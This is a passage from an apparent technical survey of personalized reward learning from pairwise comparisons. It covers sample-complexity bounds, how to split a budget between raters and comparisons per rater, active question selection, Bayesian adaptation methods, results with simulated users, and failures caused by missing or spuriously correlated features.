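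The bound is useful for testing a finished predictor, but it is a poor guide to training one. A personal predictor needs Ana's weights, and the proposition takes them as given. If every rater makes one comparison, the rater labels are useless for fitting weights, because no label appears twice. (Barreto and colleagues allow the same person to be drawn again, which would eventually solve this in a small population. In a population of millions, 10,000 draws would produce hardly any repeats.)

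### The price of choosing among many predictors

Training picks whichever predictor has the lowest loss on the sample, and with enough candidates some will do well by luck. Proposition 2 covers this case. It limits how much worse the chosen predictor can be than the best one available. The limit is twice the earlier bound plus 4α, with g replaced by

g_α = ln(2·N_α/δ)

The capacity of the set of candidates is measured by N_α, the smallest number of predictors such that every candidate has one among them whose loss is always within α of its own. The researchers can pick whichever α gives the best result. The result depends on N_α only through its logarithm, so a much larger set of candidates weakens it only modestly. But if a predictor may give any probability to any person on any pair, the researchers' upper limit on that logarithm grows in proportion to the number of people in the population.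 A shared feature map avoids this by restricting how people can differ.

Letting the predictor distinguish between people therefore has the drawback of adding capacity, and the larger set contains better predictors only if people disagree. When they do, it may also reduce V_between, since people with unusual tastes no longer get consistently bad predictions.

The company can't use Proposition 2 to decide how many raters to hire. The proposition's bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only if the number of raters exceeds about 4/3 of ln N_α. That logarithm typically grows with the number of adjustable parameters, and Barreto and colleagues trained about two billion parameters with at most 100 simulated raters. Their model still worked, so the bound is far too loose for networks of this kind.

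In those simulations, accuracy for new users improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test the trade-off, because the researchers kept the comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the total rose too. In their default set-up, 60 raters each made about 3,200 error-free choices, far more than one comparison per person.

### What each person has to supply

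Park and colleagues ask how much reward a person loses when a policy trained on their estimated reward replaces the best policy for them. They make four main assumptions:

1. Realisability: everyone's true reward is w_h · φ(τ) for some feature map in the set that the procedure searches, and no weight vector exceeds a certain length.
2. Diversity: the raters' weights cover every direction. For any direction u of length one, the sum of (w_h · u)² over the m raters is at least a constant times m/d.
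3. Uniqueness: if two feature maps give nearly the same rewards for a diverse set of weights, they are nearly the same map after a rotation or reflection.
4. Concentration: with enough pairs, the variances and covariances of the features in the sample are within 10% of their true values, for every candidate map at once.

Ana and Ben illustrate the diversity condition. If half of 1,000 raters have Ana's weights and half have Ben's, the sum is about 1,430 in the best-covered direction and 340 in the worst. If 990 have Ana's and 10 have Ben's, the sum in the worst direction falls to 16, and the data give very little information about how Ben's tastes differ from Ana's.

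Uniqueness is a strong assumption for neural networks. It requires that two maps that agree on average over the data also agree on every trajectory, including rare ones on which two networks could easily differ. Park and colleagues show that the assumption holds for a linear map φ(τ) = A · e(τ) if the rows of A are perpendicular and of length one and the embeddings vary in every direction. For such a map, concentration takes roughly as many pairs as the embedding has dimensions.

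Under these assumptions, and leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, the loss for every rater is at most of the order

√( d · ln(N/δ)/(m·n) + (d + ln(m/δ))/n )

Here N is again a measure of capacity. The first term is the error in the shared features, which are learned from all the raters' comparisons, so its denominator contains the total number of comparisons, m·n. The second term is the error in one person's weights, which only that person's comparisons reduce. The same two terms apply to a new person, with ln(1/δ) instead of ln(m/δ). The features can therefore be learned from the raters' data, but estimating a new person's weights still requires comparisons from that person.

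Sharing a feature map reduces the model's capacity. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, eight features and 1,000 raters, a shared linear map has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries and the raters' weights add 8,000, for a total of about 41,000 parameters. Without a shared map, each rater needs 4,096 weights, for a total of about 4.1 million. ln N is at most roughly proportional to these counts, so sharing reduces the bound on it about a hundredfold. Even so, the shared map has more entries than the company has comparisons (10,000), so the company would need a penalty or some other restriction to fit it.

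For a linear map, the first term does not vanish as raters join, because each one brings eight more weights. Substituting the count, and ignoring logarithms, splits it into

d² · 4,096/(m·n) + d²/n

The two parts are equal at 4,096 raters. Well beyond that number, recruiting more raters without asking each of them more questions barely improves the guarantee.

Park and colleagues also prove that, with more than six features (d) and enough comparisons per person (n), there are problems in which no method can guarantee any rater a loss smaller than a constant times √(d/n). Halving this lower bound takes four times as many comparisons from each person, however many other people take part. The upper bound for a linear map is of the order d/√n, which is larger by a factor of √d. With eight features, that is a factor of 2.8 in the loss, or eight in the number of comparisons. These results don't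 show whether a better method or a better proof would close the gap. Earlier theory on learning shared features for several tasks has the same gap.

Like Proposition 2, these formulas describe how errors scale but can't predict their size. Going by their definitions, the omitted constants multiply the first term under the root by more than 6,000 if rewards range from −1 to 1, and they grow exponentially with the range. This is because the proof allows for the worst case, where someone almost always picks the same option and so reveals little about how far apart the two rewards are.

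### Which differences between raters matter

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) weakens the diversity condition. Weights that cover all d directions are still sufficient, but the raters' weights need only cover the directions in which an error could change somebody's best answer. For example, if the learned map misjudges a robot's colour, but nobody cares enough about colour for the error to change which robot suits them best, the raters' weights don't have to cover that direction.

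Kang proves that if this condition holds, a simple method that refits the model after every choice loses only a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons when the condition holds, so reaching an expected loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to ln(1/ε).

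This looks much better than the square-root rate of Park and colleagues, but it needs the extra assumption that each person's best answer beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. A model that is accurate enough then picks the best answer and loses nothing. But two answers to the same prompt can be almost equally good, and a small margin makes the constants very large. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the closest model that recommends wrong answers has an average loss only 0.01 higher than the true model's. Kang's formula then requires about 9 million comparisons to cut the bound by a factor of 2.7. Fewer comparisons can be enough in practice. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, mistakes had become rare within the first 200,000 comparisons.

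The theorems cover a fixed, finite set of users who all supply data. They don't guarantee anything for a new person who cares about something that none of those users cared about.

Diverse raters make it easier to estimate a structure that everyone shares, but when the sharing is only approximate, they also make it harder for one small structure to fit everybody. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for their personal adapters includes a bias term related to how diverse the users' preferences are.

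### When each person answers too few questions

Suppose Ana makes a single comparison and picks τ1, whose features differ from those of τ2 by (2, −1). Weights of (20, −10) give her choice a probability of almost 1. If she had picked τ2, weights of (−20, 10) would have given that choice the same probability. Any feature map that distinguishes the two recordings can fit either choice this way, so her choice gives no reason to prefer one map to another. Penalising long weight vectors doesn't help, because the two vectors have the same length. A model that assumes everyone's weights share a common part can still learn that part, but not how people differ from it.

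If the feature differences are linearly independent and the weights are unconstrained, a rater's d weights can fit any answers to d or fewer comparisons. The rater's choices can therefore contradict a feature map only if the rater makes at least d + 1 comparisons.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove a similar result for ideal points. In their model, everyone measures distance in the same unknown way. If the items are embedded in D dimensions, D or fewer comparisons per person generally reveal nothing about the shared distance, even with infinitely many people who report exactly how much better one item is than the other. This is because each person gives at most D answers and adds D unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point. Canal and colleagues had earlier shown that on the order of D + D²/m comparisons per person are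 enough, where m is the number of people. Adding people therefore reduces the number of comparisons each person must make to learn the shared distance, but each still needs on the order of D comparisons to locate their own ideal point.

An exception occurs when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few dimensions. A person's answers to a few questions about one group then help determine the distance within that group, and Wang and colleagues combine the results from different groups. A similar design might help with reward features, but their proof doesn't cover it.

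Asking a different kind of question can also help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers infinitely many people who each make one pairwise choice, with known features. If half the people have weights β and the other half −β, every pair splits 50 to 50. A population of indifferent people would produce the same data, so one pairwise choice per person can't reveal the distribution of weights.

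One choice per person among three options can distinguish these populations. Suppose three robots have speeds 0, 1 and 2, half the people have a weight of 2 on speed, and the other half have −2. Then 44% choose the slowest robot, 12% the middle one and 44% the fastest, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Under mild conditions, including enough variety in the options, such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. Learning Ana's own weight still requires asking her more questions, because one choice doesn't show with any certainty which group she belongs to.

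Repeating a question works too, at least in theory. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, want to rank chatbots by their average reward over users and tasks. One comparison per user and task can give the wrong order, for the same reason that anonymous comparisons can. Several answers from the same person to the same question reveal more about that person's reward difference. One of their methods scores a series of n answers as

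H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

For Ana's choice between τ1 and τ2, where the true reward difference is 1.5, the expected score is 0.64 with one answer, 1.13 with three and 1.46 with ten. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers, n. If the smallest gap between two chatbots' average rewards is G, about ln(1/G) repeats are enough, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can use fewer in general. A more obvious estimate, which cuts off impossible values, can need 1/G² repeats. The number of people Aiyer and Shao's method samples still grows as 1/G², so most of the budget goes on finding more people.

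Asking Ana about the same pair twice is a problem because she would remember her first answer. Aiyer and Shao need these repeats because they assume no connection between a person's rewards for different options. With a shared feature map, different pairs can replace the repeats, since every comparison Ana makes is evidence about the same d weights.

### Dividing a budget

Barreto and colleagues' advice therefore conflicts with what fitting the model requires. With eight features, d/n, the main part of the personal error in Park and colleagues' formula, is 0.08 for 100 comparisons per person, 0.8 for ten and 8 for one. Splitting the comparisons so that each person makes only one gives the most reliable population average but the worst estimate of each person.

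For training data, it makes sense to set the number of comparisons per rater at several times d and use the rest of the budget for more raters. For example, Proposition 1 gives a bound of 0.027 for 200 raters with 50 comparisons each (d/n = 0.16), against 0.043 for 100 raters with 100 each. "Several times" is a judgement, because neither theory has constants good enough to calculate an exact multiple. Some methods, such as PReF, also need different raters to judge the same pairs.

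Test data call for more people and fewer comparisons each, but one each is still too few for a personal model. Every test person first has to answer some questions so that the system can estimate their weights. If that takes a comparisons, and the rest of the budget goes on testing, the variance of the measured loss is lowest at about

n = √(a · V_within/V_between)

With a = 20 and the variances used earlier, this gives nine test comparisons per person. Using nine takes about 40% of the budget that one per person would need for the same precision. Recruitment costs can also be included in a, which raises the number of test comparisons per person.

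Data that companies collect in passing often contain too few comparisons per person to fit personal weights. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average. That many users is plenty for estimating the population's average preferences, but a typical user cast too few votes to determine eight weights.

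## Estimating a new person's weights from a few comparisons

With the feature map fixed, the weights are all that remains to learn about a new person. Suppose Ana has just joined the system and has answered a few questions. Adaptation looks for the weight vector w that maximises

Σ log σ(w · Δφi) − (β/2) · ‖w‖²

Here Δφi stands for the features of the trajectory she chose in comparison i minus those of the one she rejected, and β sets the strength of a penalty on long weight vectors. (Shenfeld and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign. This must be a slip, since the weights would then grow without limit.)

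When the features are known, estimating a new person's weights is the logistic regression described earlier, a convex problem with a single best w. It also takes little compute. Thonet and colleagues fitted 20 weights for each of eight simulated users in about seven seconds on an ordinary processor. Training full reward models on the same data took about 50 minutes on a data-centre chip.

Ana's answers are scarce, and one is not enough to correct the weights here. As shown earlier, when she picks τ1 over τ2, whose features differ by (2, −1), the first gradient step from w = 0 gives (1, −0.5), with the wrong sign on distance. Running the fit to the end with β = 1 gives about (0.47, −0.24), which still points in the same direction. A single comparison can only move the weights along its own feature difference, so correcting the sign requires a different pair.

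### Choosing the next question

To find a useful second pair, the system can work out how firmly Ana's answers determine her weights in each direction. The matrix

H = Σ σ′(w · Δφi) · Δφi Δφiᵀ + β · I, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. For Ana's first comparison, with β = 1 and w = 0, σ′ is 0.25 and H has rows (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25). Its curvature is 2.25 along (2, −1) and 1 along (1, 2), the direction at right angles to it. The penalty alone accounts for that 1, so Ana's answer revealed nothing about (1, 2).

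The next pair should therefore differ along (1, 2), for example with one robot moving one unit faster than the other and keeping two units farther from people. Ana would pick that robot 88% of the time. If she picks it here, the penalised fit moves to about (0.71, 0.24). Both signs are now right, but the weight on speed is three times the weight on distance when it should be twice.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, scores each possible pair by the largest error that its predicted reward difference could plausibly contain. With some simplification, the score is proportional to

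√(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ)

In the example, a pair that differs by (1, 2) scores 2.24, and repeating the first question scores 1.49. The proof behind the rule has a constant that grows exponentially with the number of features, but it multiplies every pair's score equally, so it doesn't affect which pair is chosen. PReF steers a language model to write two answers whose features lie on opposite sides of the least certain direction, so it doesn't have to search existing pairs.

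In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. In Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić's *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people designing signals for a small home robot took 27 seconds on average to choose a favourite from three options. At that pace, 15 questions would take about seven minutes and 40 would take 18.

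PReF's score rises with the size of the feature difference, even when the answer is easy to predict. If Ana would prefer the same robot under every plausible weight vector, her answer reveals little about her weights, however different the robots are. Roboticists often use a criterion that accounts for this, but it requires a probability for each possible weight vector.

### Starting from a prior

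A Bayesian method begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weight vectors before the person has answered anything. Each answer turns it into a posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) · Π σ(w · Δφi)

Maximising the penalised likelihood above gives the most probable w under a normal prior centred on zero with variance 1/β. Zero is a poor guess for most people, since it predicts even odds for every choice. The system could instead centre the prior on the raters' average weights, which for Ana and Ben are (0.6, 1). With β = 1, Ana's first answer then moves the estimate to about (1.03, 0.78). Both signs are right after one question. Her answer lowered the second weight, but it stayed positive because the prior started it at 1.

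A full Bayesian method keeps the whole distribution. Take Dan, a new user who is equally likely to have Ana's weights or Ben's. The expected information in a question is the uncertainty about his answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the system knew his weights:

| Question | Picks the first, with Ana's weights | Picks the first, with Ben's weights | Expected information |
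|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 or τ2 | 82% | 25% | 0.25 bits |
| τ1 or τ3 | 5% | 35% | 0.12 bits |
| τ2 or τ3 | 1% | 62% | 0.38 bits |

The system should ask Dan to compare τ2 and τ3. If he picks τ2, the probability that he has Ben's weights rises to 98%. If he picks τ3, the probability that he has Ana's weights rises only to 72%, since Ben would often pick τ3 too. In that case, the system should predict a 66% probability that Dan prefers τ1 to τ2, averaging over Ana's and Ben's weights according to how likely each is. A method that used only Ana's weights, the more likely of the two, would predict 82%.

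*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calculated the expected information from every candidate pair in a dataset and asked about the pair with the most. This method needed less data than random questions in both of the paper's robot tasks. The software library *APReL* (2021) offers this kind of question selection for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and can also start from a person's demonstrations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extended the information criterion to neural reward models with many parameters, which isn't necessary for estimating a new person's few weights.

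Searching for the best question takes time when a robot's possible trajectories form a continuum. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore selects several questions at once. This reduces the computing time per question, but later questions in a batch can't depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the person may have to answer more questions.

Learning the weights as precisely as possible can also be the wrong aim. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that different reward functions often rank all trajectories identically. For Ana, weights of (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) make the same robot the best choice, so a question that distinguishes them shows only how consistently she chooses. The paper's method instead chooses questions using measures of how far apart two reward functions are.

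The features also affect how fast the weights can be learned. Dennler and colleagues had 42 people rank videos, sounds or head movements for the robot, and updated a posterior over linear weights after each of 100 comparisons taken from the rankings. They tried several feature maps, some learned from which behaviours 25 earlier users had chosen to try out on the robot. They measured progress by the cosine similarity between the estimated weights and a target, averaged over the 100 comparisons. With eight features, the best map learned from users' explorations scored 0.44 for sounds, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. For videos the scores were 0.32 and 0.27, and for head movements 0.28 and 0.21.

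More features could make learning much slower. The map that scored 0.44 for sounds with eight features scored 0.18 with 128. These scores are only a rough guide to how well the method estimated each person's weights, because the target was the feature vector of that person's favourite behaviour, which needn't match their true weights.

### Two Bayesian methods from 2026

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces a method called VRF, which replaces the fitting step with a neural network. For each comparison i, the network guesses where the person lies in a space of preferences, with a mean μi and a variance si². VRF then combines the guesses, giving more weight to the confident ones:

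variance = 1 / Σ (1/si²), mean = variance · Σ (μi/si²)

When two guesses are combined, the one with lower variance counts more. In one dimension, a guess of 1 with variance 1 and a guess of 3 with variance 4 combine to a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8. The person's weights depend on how close the combined distribution is to each of several reference distributions learned from the raters, so a new person with few answers benefits from patterns common among other people.

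The variance shrinks with every answer, whether or not the answers agree. If both guesses had been 1, the variance would still be 0.8. Since the network processes each comparison separately, it can't detect that one answer contradicts another. In a case study, a user whose choices ranged over five styles got a wider distribution than one whose choices fell mostly into two, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

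VRF also moves uncertain predictions towards 50%. If the predicted reward difference has mean M and variance V, the probability becomes

σ(M / √(1 + πV/8))

With M = 1.5 and V = 4, the prediction is 72% instead of 82%. In VRF, V measures how much the shared reward functions disagree about a pair, after weighting them for this person. V can stay large even when someone with mixed tastes has answered thousands of questions, so it doesn't reflect only missing data.

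Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the method in *The Missing Coefficients*, uses between 16 and 29 reward functions that the researchers chose in advance, so it needs no raters. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and their prior treats all the reward functions alike. The person's temperature has a separate prior. After the person answers the comparisons, the method draws samples from the posterior and uses the average weights to blend a set of specialised models. If the statistical model is right, this average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. Someone who has answered no comparisons gets equal weights.

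To check the posterior's uncertainty, the researchers simulated people from the method's own prior and choice rule. The 90% intervals for w/T, the weights divided by the temperature, contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten answers and 89.2% after 25, so the uncertainty estimates were accurate. But intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and widths, so 25 answers had hardly reduced the uncertainty. This is unsurprising with 16 or more weights to learn. In some settings, coverage fell when the researchers changed the prior.

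### Users who follow a formula

Most of the evidence on how many comparisons a method needs to adapt to a new person comes from simulated users, whose preferences researchers generated with formulas or language models. These experiments test whether a method can recover those preferences, but not whether real people's preferences have the same structure.

Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 formulas, each of which computes one property of an answer. Some properties are simple, such as the answer's length or the share of its words that are adverbs, while others depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. A simulated user gives each property a weight of 1 (like) or −1 (dislike), so there are 8,192 possible users. The user always picks the answer with the higher weighted total. In the standard set-up, a user had a 70% chance of liking each property.

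The model never saw the formulas. It learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters, then adapted to 500 new users:

| Answers from each new user | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

The figure for 30 answers is uncertain by about eight points either way, but ten answers are clearly enough for a useful personal model, and going from 30 to 90 adds little. These users never make mistakes, so the remaining errors come from imperfect features and weights.

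A pooled reward model predicted the same users' choices with 63% accuracy. Personalisation therefore made predictions worse for users who had answered five questions or fewer. A system could avoid this by starting from the average rater's weights and adjusting them as the user answers questions.

Other ways of using ten answers did worse. Refitting the pooled model's final layer (1,024 numbers for each user) raised accuracy only from 62.6% with no adaptation to 62.9%. Barreto and colleagues also tried a version of Park and colleagues' method, which keeps training a small network along with the new users' weights. It reached 55% with three layers and 52% with five. Even with 100 answers per user, both versions stayed below the pooled model.

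Adaptation also helped when the learned reward was used to pick the best of up to 40 candidate answers. Its advantage grew as users' tastes became more varied, because the pooled model's accuracy fell while the personal model's hardly changed.

A second experiment used existing reward models as simulated users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Barreto and colleagues learned features from all but one of the models, then used 50 comparisons to fit weights for the one left out. The personal model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The reward models' preferences are closer to real tastes because developers had trained them on human choices, but each model represents the average of many people. Their choices matched so often that the researchers kept only the comparisons on which at least three models differed from the majority.

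PersonalLLM, the dataset with ten reward models, also has simulated users whose rewards are weighted sums of those models' scores. This gives them exactly the structure that a shared feature map assumes. VRF's developers compared six methods on it, and these are the accuracies for the most diverse set of users:

| Method | Raters | New people |
|---|---|---|
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
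| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |

The pooled model was 90% accurate, so even these users agreed about most pairs. For new people, the pooled model beat all four earlier personalised methods. PReF fitted its raters well, but its accuracy was 13 points lower for new people. VRF's advantage was much smaller on PRISM, where its accuracy for new people was 61.6%, against 60.8% for PAL and 60.2% for the pooled model.

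VRF's predicted probabilities were usually closer to the true frequencies than the pooled model's. The average gap fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points on PersonalLLM and from 8.4 to 2.7 on PRISM, but the gap rose slightly on one of two versions of the Reddit summarisation data. The comparison didn't include the other personalised methods, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling uncertainty and how much from personalisation.

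VRF also adapts faster. After the language model has processed a person's answers, VRF computes the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit the weights take 83 to 114 milliseconds. The difference is too small for one user to notice, but for a million users, VRF needs ten minutes of computing and the other methods need about 30 hours.

### Users played by language models

For one of their datasets, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play 84 users. Each user preferred two traits in an answer, such as formality and concision, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, with instructions to give the two answers in each comparison contrasting traits. This probably makes users' preferences easier to detect than in ordinary conversations, because the answers differ in the same ways as the users' preferences.

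PReF needed only five answers from a new user to predict choices better than a pooled reward model. A reward model trained on one user's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed for the same result. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with VPL, which reads a person's choices with an encoder, and PAL, which gives each person an ideal point:

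| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these numbers as a measure of how well each method predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates for the responses each method produced. Either way, VPL did as well as PReF with five answers and stopped improving after ten.

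This ranking conflicts with the one from PersonalLLM, where PAL beat PReF by eight points on new people. Barreto and colleagues' model scored 61.6% on four simulated raters who had all supplied training data, about the same as the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported for VPL in a similar test. The other two teams ran their rivals' methods themselves, on different simulated users, and each found that its own method did best overall. The results don't support a general ranking of the methods.

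In Shenfeld and colleagues' second dataset, GPT-4o played PRISM's participants, who had written instructions telling a chatbot how to behave. A language-model judge preferred answers that followed those instructions over standard answers 62% of the time. With PReF, the rate was 77% after five comparisons and 80% after ten. However, GPT-4o's profiles of the participants also included each person's age, values, religion and ratings of what they wanted from a chatbot. PReF could infer all of this from GPT-4o's choices, while the other method used only the instructions.

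Thonet and colleagues asked every simulated user the same questions. GPT-4o played ten fantasy characters choosing between three actions, and eight users choosing between four explanations of a topic. Weights fitted to 20 features, which GPT-4o named and a smaller model scored, predicted 69% of the characters' choices and 75% of the users'. Guessing would give 33% and 25%. A reward model trained separately for each user reached 64% and 72%. On the explanations, accuracy held up when the researchers cut the training questions from 50 to 16, so a short questionnaire can work even when everyone gets the same questions.

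In the tests of Bayesian Pairwise Merging, language models played six or seven personas per task and also judged the results. With 100 answers from each persona, the personalised model beat an equal blend of the specialised models in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. It already had an advantage with ten answers.

However, the personas usually preferred outputs produced by fitting the same choice model by maximum likelihood, with no prior. The Bayesian version won only 28% of comparisons against these outputs for summaries, 45% for captions and 43% for stories. Its weights did vary less from one sample of 100 answers to another. This may be because the prior pulls everyone towards equal weights, which steadies the estimate but makes the model less personal.

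### Showing the answers to a language model

A system could also predict a person's next choice without features or weights, by putting their earlier choices in a language model's prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, giving them ten choices from each of their formula-based users. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that the models didn't use the examples and instead applied their own standards, which had little to do with adverbs or word length.

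They checked this with a simulated user who always chose the answer that GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini predicted 63% of this user's choices with no examples and 62% with ten. GPT-4o predicted 64% with ten. So the models could predict a preference like their own, but the examples didn't help.

The wording of the prompt may be part of the cause. It instructed the model to act as an "impartial judge" of quality and to be "as objective as possible", but not to predict what this particular person would prefer. It presented the earlier choices as examples to help the model understand the task.

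Thonet and colleagues also got poor results from this approach. With all of a user's training choices in the prompt, the models correctly predicted 38% to 46% of the fantasy characters' choices and 27% to 38% of the choices between explanations. But these models were small, with about three or four billion parameters, and they had to reply with an option's number, which the researchers think is unnatural for them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, so neither set of results is good evidence of how current leading models would do with the same ten answers.

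## Preferences the feature map cannot represent

Emma is a new user of the delivery robot. She doesn't mind how fast it moves or how close it comes to people. She only wants it to be quiet, and her reward falls by one point for each unit of noise. The feature map records only speed and distance, so it has no feature for noise.

Suppose Emma compares two recordings with the same speed and distance, but the robot in one of them has a squeaky wheel. Both recordings have the same features, so every weight vector gives them the same reward and the model predicts a 50% chance that she will prefer each one. However many times she rejects the squeaky robot, the prediction stays the same and the weights don't move, because each comparison changes them in proportion to the feature difference, which is zero here.

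### When another feature stands in for the missing one

Faster robots are usually louder. Suppose noise and speed have the same value in every recording Emma has judged. Weights of (−1, 0) on speed and distance then reproduce her choice probabilities exactly, but the model represents her dislike of noise as a dislike of speed.

The error appears when speed and noise are no longer correlated. If Emma compares a slow robot with a squeaky wheel (speed 1, noise 4) to a fast robot with a silent motor (speed 3, noise 0), the model predicts that she picks the slow one 88% of the time, but she picks it 2% of the time.

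Adding a microphone fixes this only if Emma also judges pairs in which the louder robot isn't the faster one. In the old recordings, any weights on speed and noise that add up to −1 fit equally well, and a small penalty on long weight vectors would set both to −0.5. The model would then give the fast, silent robot a 73% chance, when the true figure is 98%.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage such stand-ins can do. They took three simulated robot tasks with a known reward, used that reward to generate 52,326 comparisons per task, and trained a neural network on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

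| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than one in the mouth. The reaching robot learned to spin its arm because fast rotation had been slightly correlated with success. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not the policy training.

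These networks had all the information they needed. In another test, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model, and success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99% of the time. Since the robot could feed someone without observing the food, the failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what the comparisons were based on without that information.

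Giving the reward model every available measurement is also risky, because the model may rely on an irrelevant one in place of a relevant one. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed irrelevant inputs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reliance on accidental correlations "reward confusion". High held-out accuracy doesn't rule it out, since the test comparisons usually contain the same correlations as the training data.

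A learned feature is also limited by its inputs. The neural network that Katz and colleagues trained for each driver initially received the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. That distance is the same whether the other car is ahead or behind, so the network could not directly represent a driver who dislikes having a car close behind but doesn't mind one close ahead.

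### Optimising an incomplete reward

A missing feature can do more harm as the system optimises the reward more strongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a world with these properties:

1. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises continuously with each one.
2. Resources are limited, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
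3. The system's reward rises with each of the attributes it covers, but it covers fewer than L.
4. The system pushes this reward as high as it can go.

If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still reduce an omitted attribute to increase a rewarded one.

The minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for severe harm, which is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings utility to or below any chosen level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the system can optimise some incomplete reward without this happening.

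Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward covers only the first two, and the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the rewarded attributes, utility rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). It then falls to 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), lower than at the start. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward was working.

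For Emma, the argument depends on whether quietness competes with what the robot is rewarded for. If a quiet motor were just as fast, the robot would gain nothing by being loud. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, and a system that picks the best of a few candidate answers optimises far less than that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for omitted attributes. The first is for the system to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a real gain for the person, but it is hard to hold these attributes fixed when nobody has listed them. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources needed to increase them. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared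 with the revisions.

### Noticing that the features don't explain someone

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain a person at all. In terms of comparisons, their idea amounts to

P(τ1 preferred) = σ(β · w · (φ(τ1) − φ(τ2)))

where w has a fixed length and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the features. The robot estimates β together with w. If β is low even for the best weights, the features may be missing something. One of their examples is a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down towards the table when the robot has no feature for height above the table.

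A careless person also produces a low β, so the robot can mistake carelessness for a missing feature. The researchers also acknowledge the opposite error, in which the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. This is more likely with a rich set of features, because some combination of them will roughly fit almost any single input. It takes a lot of varied input to show that no combination fits all of it.

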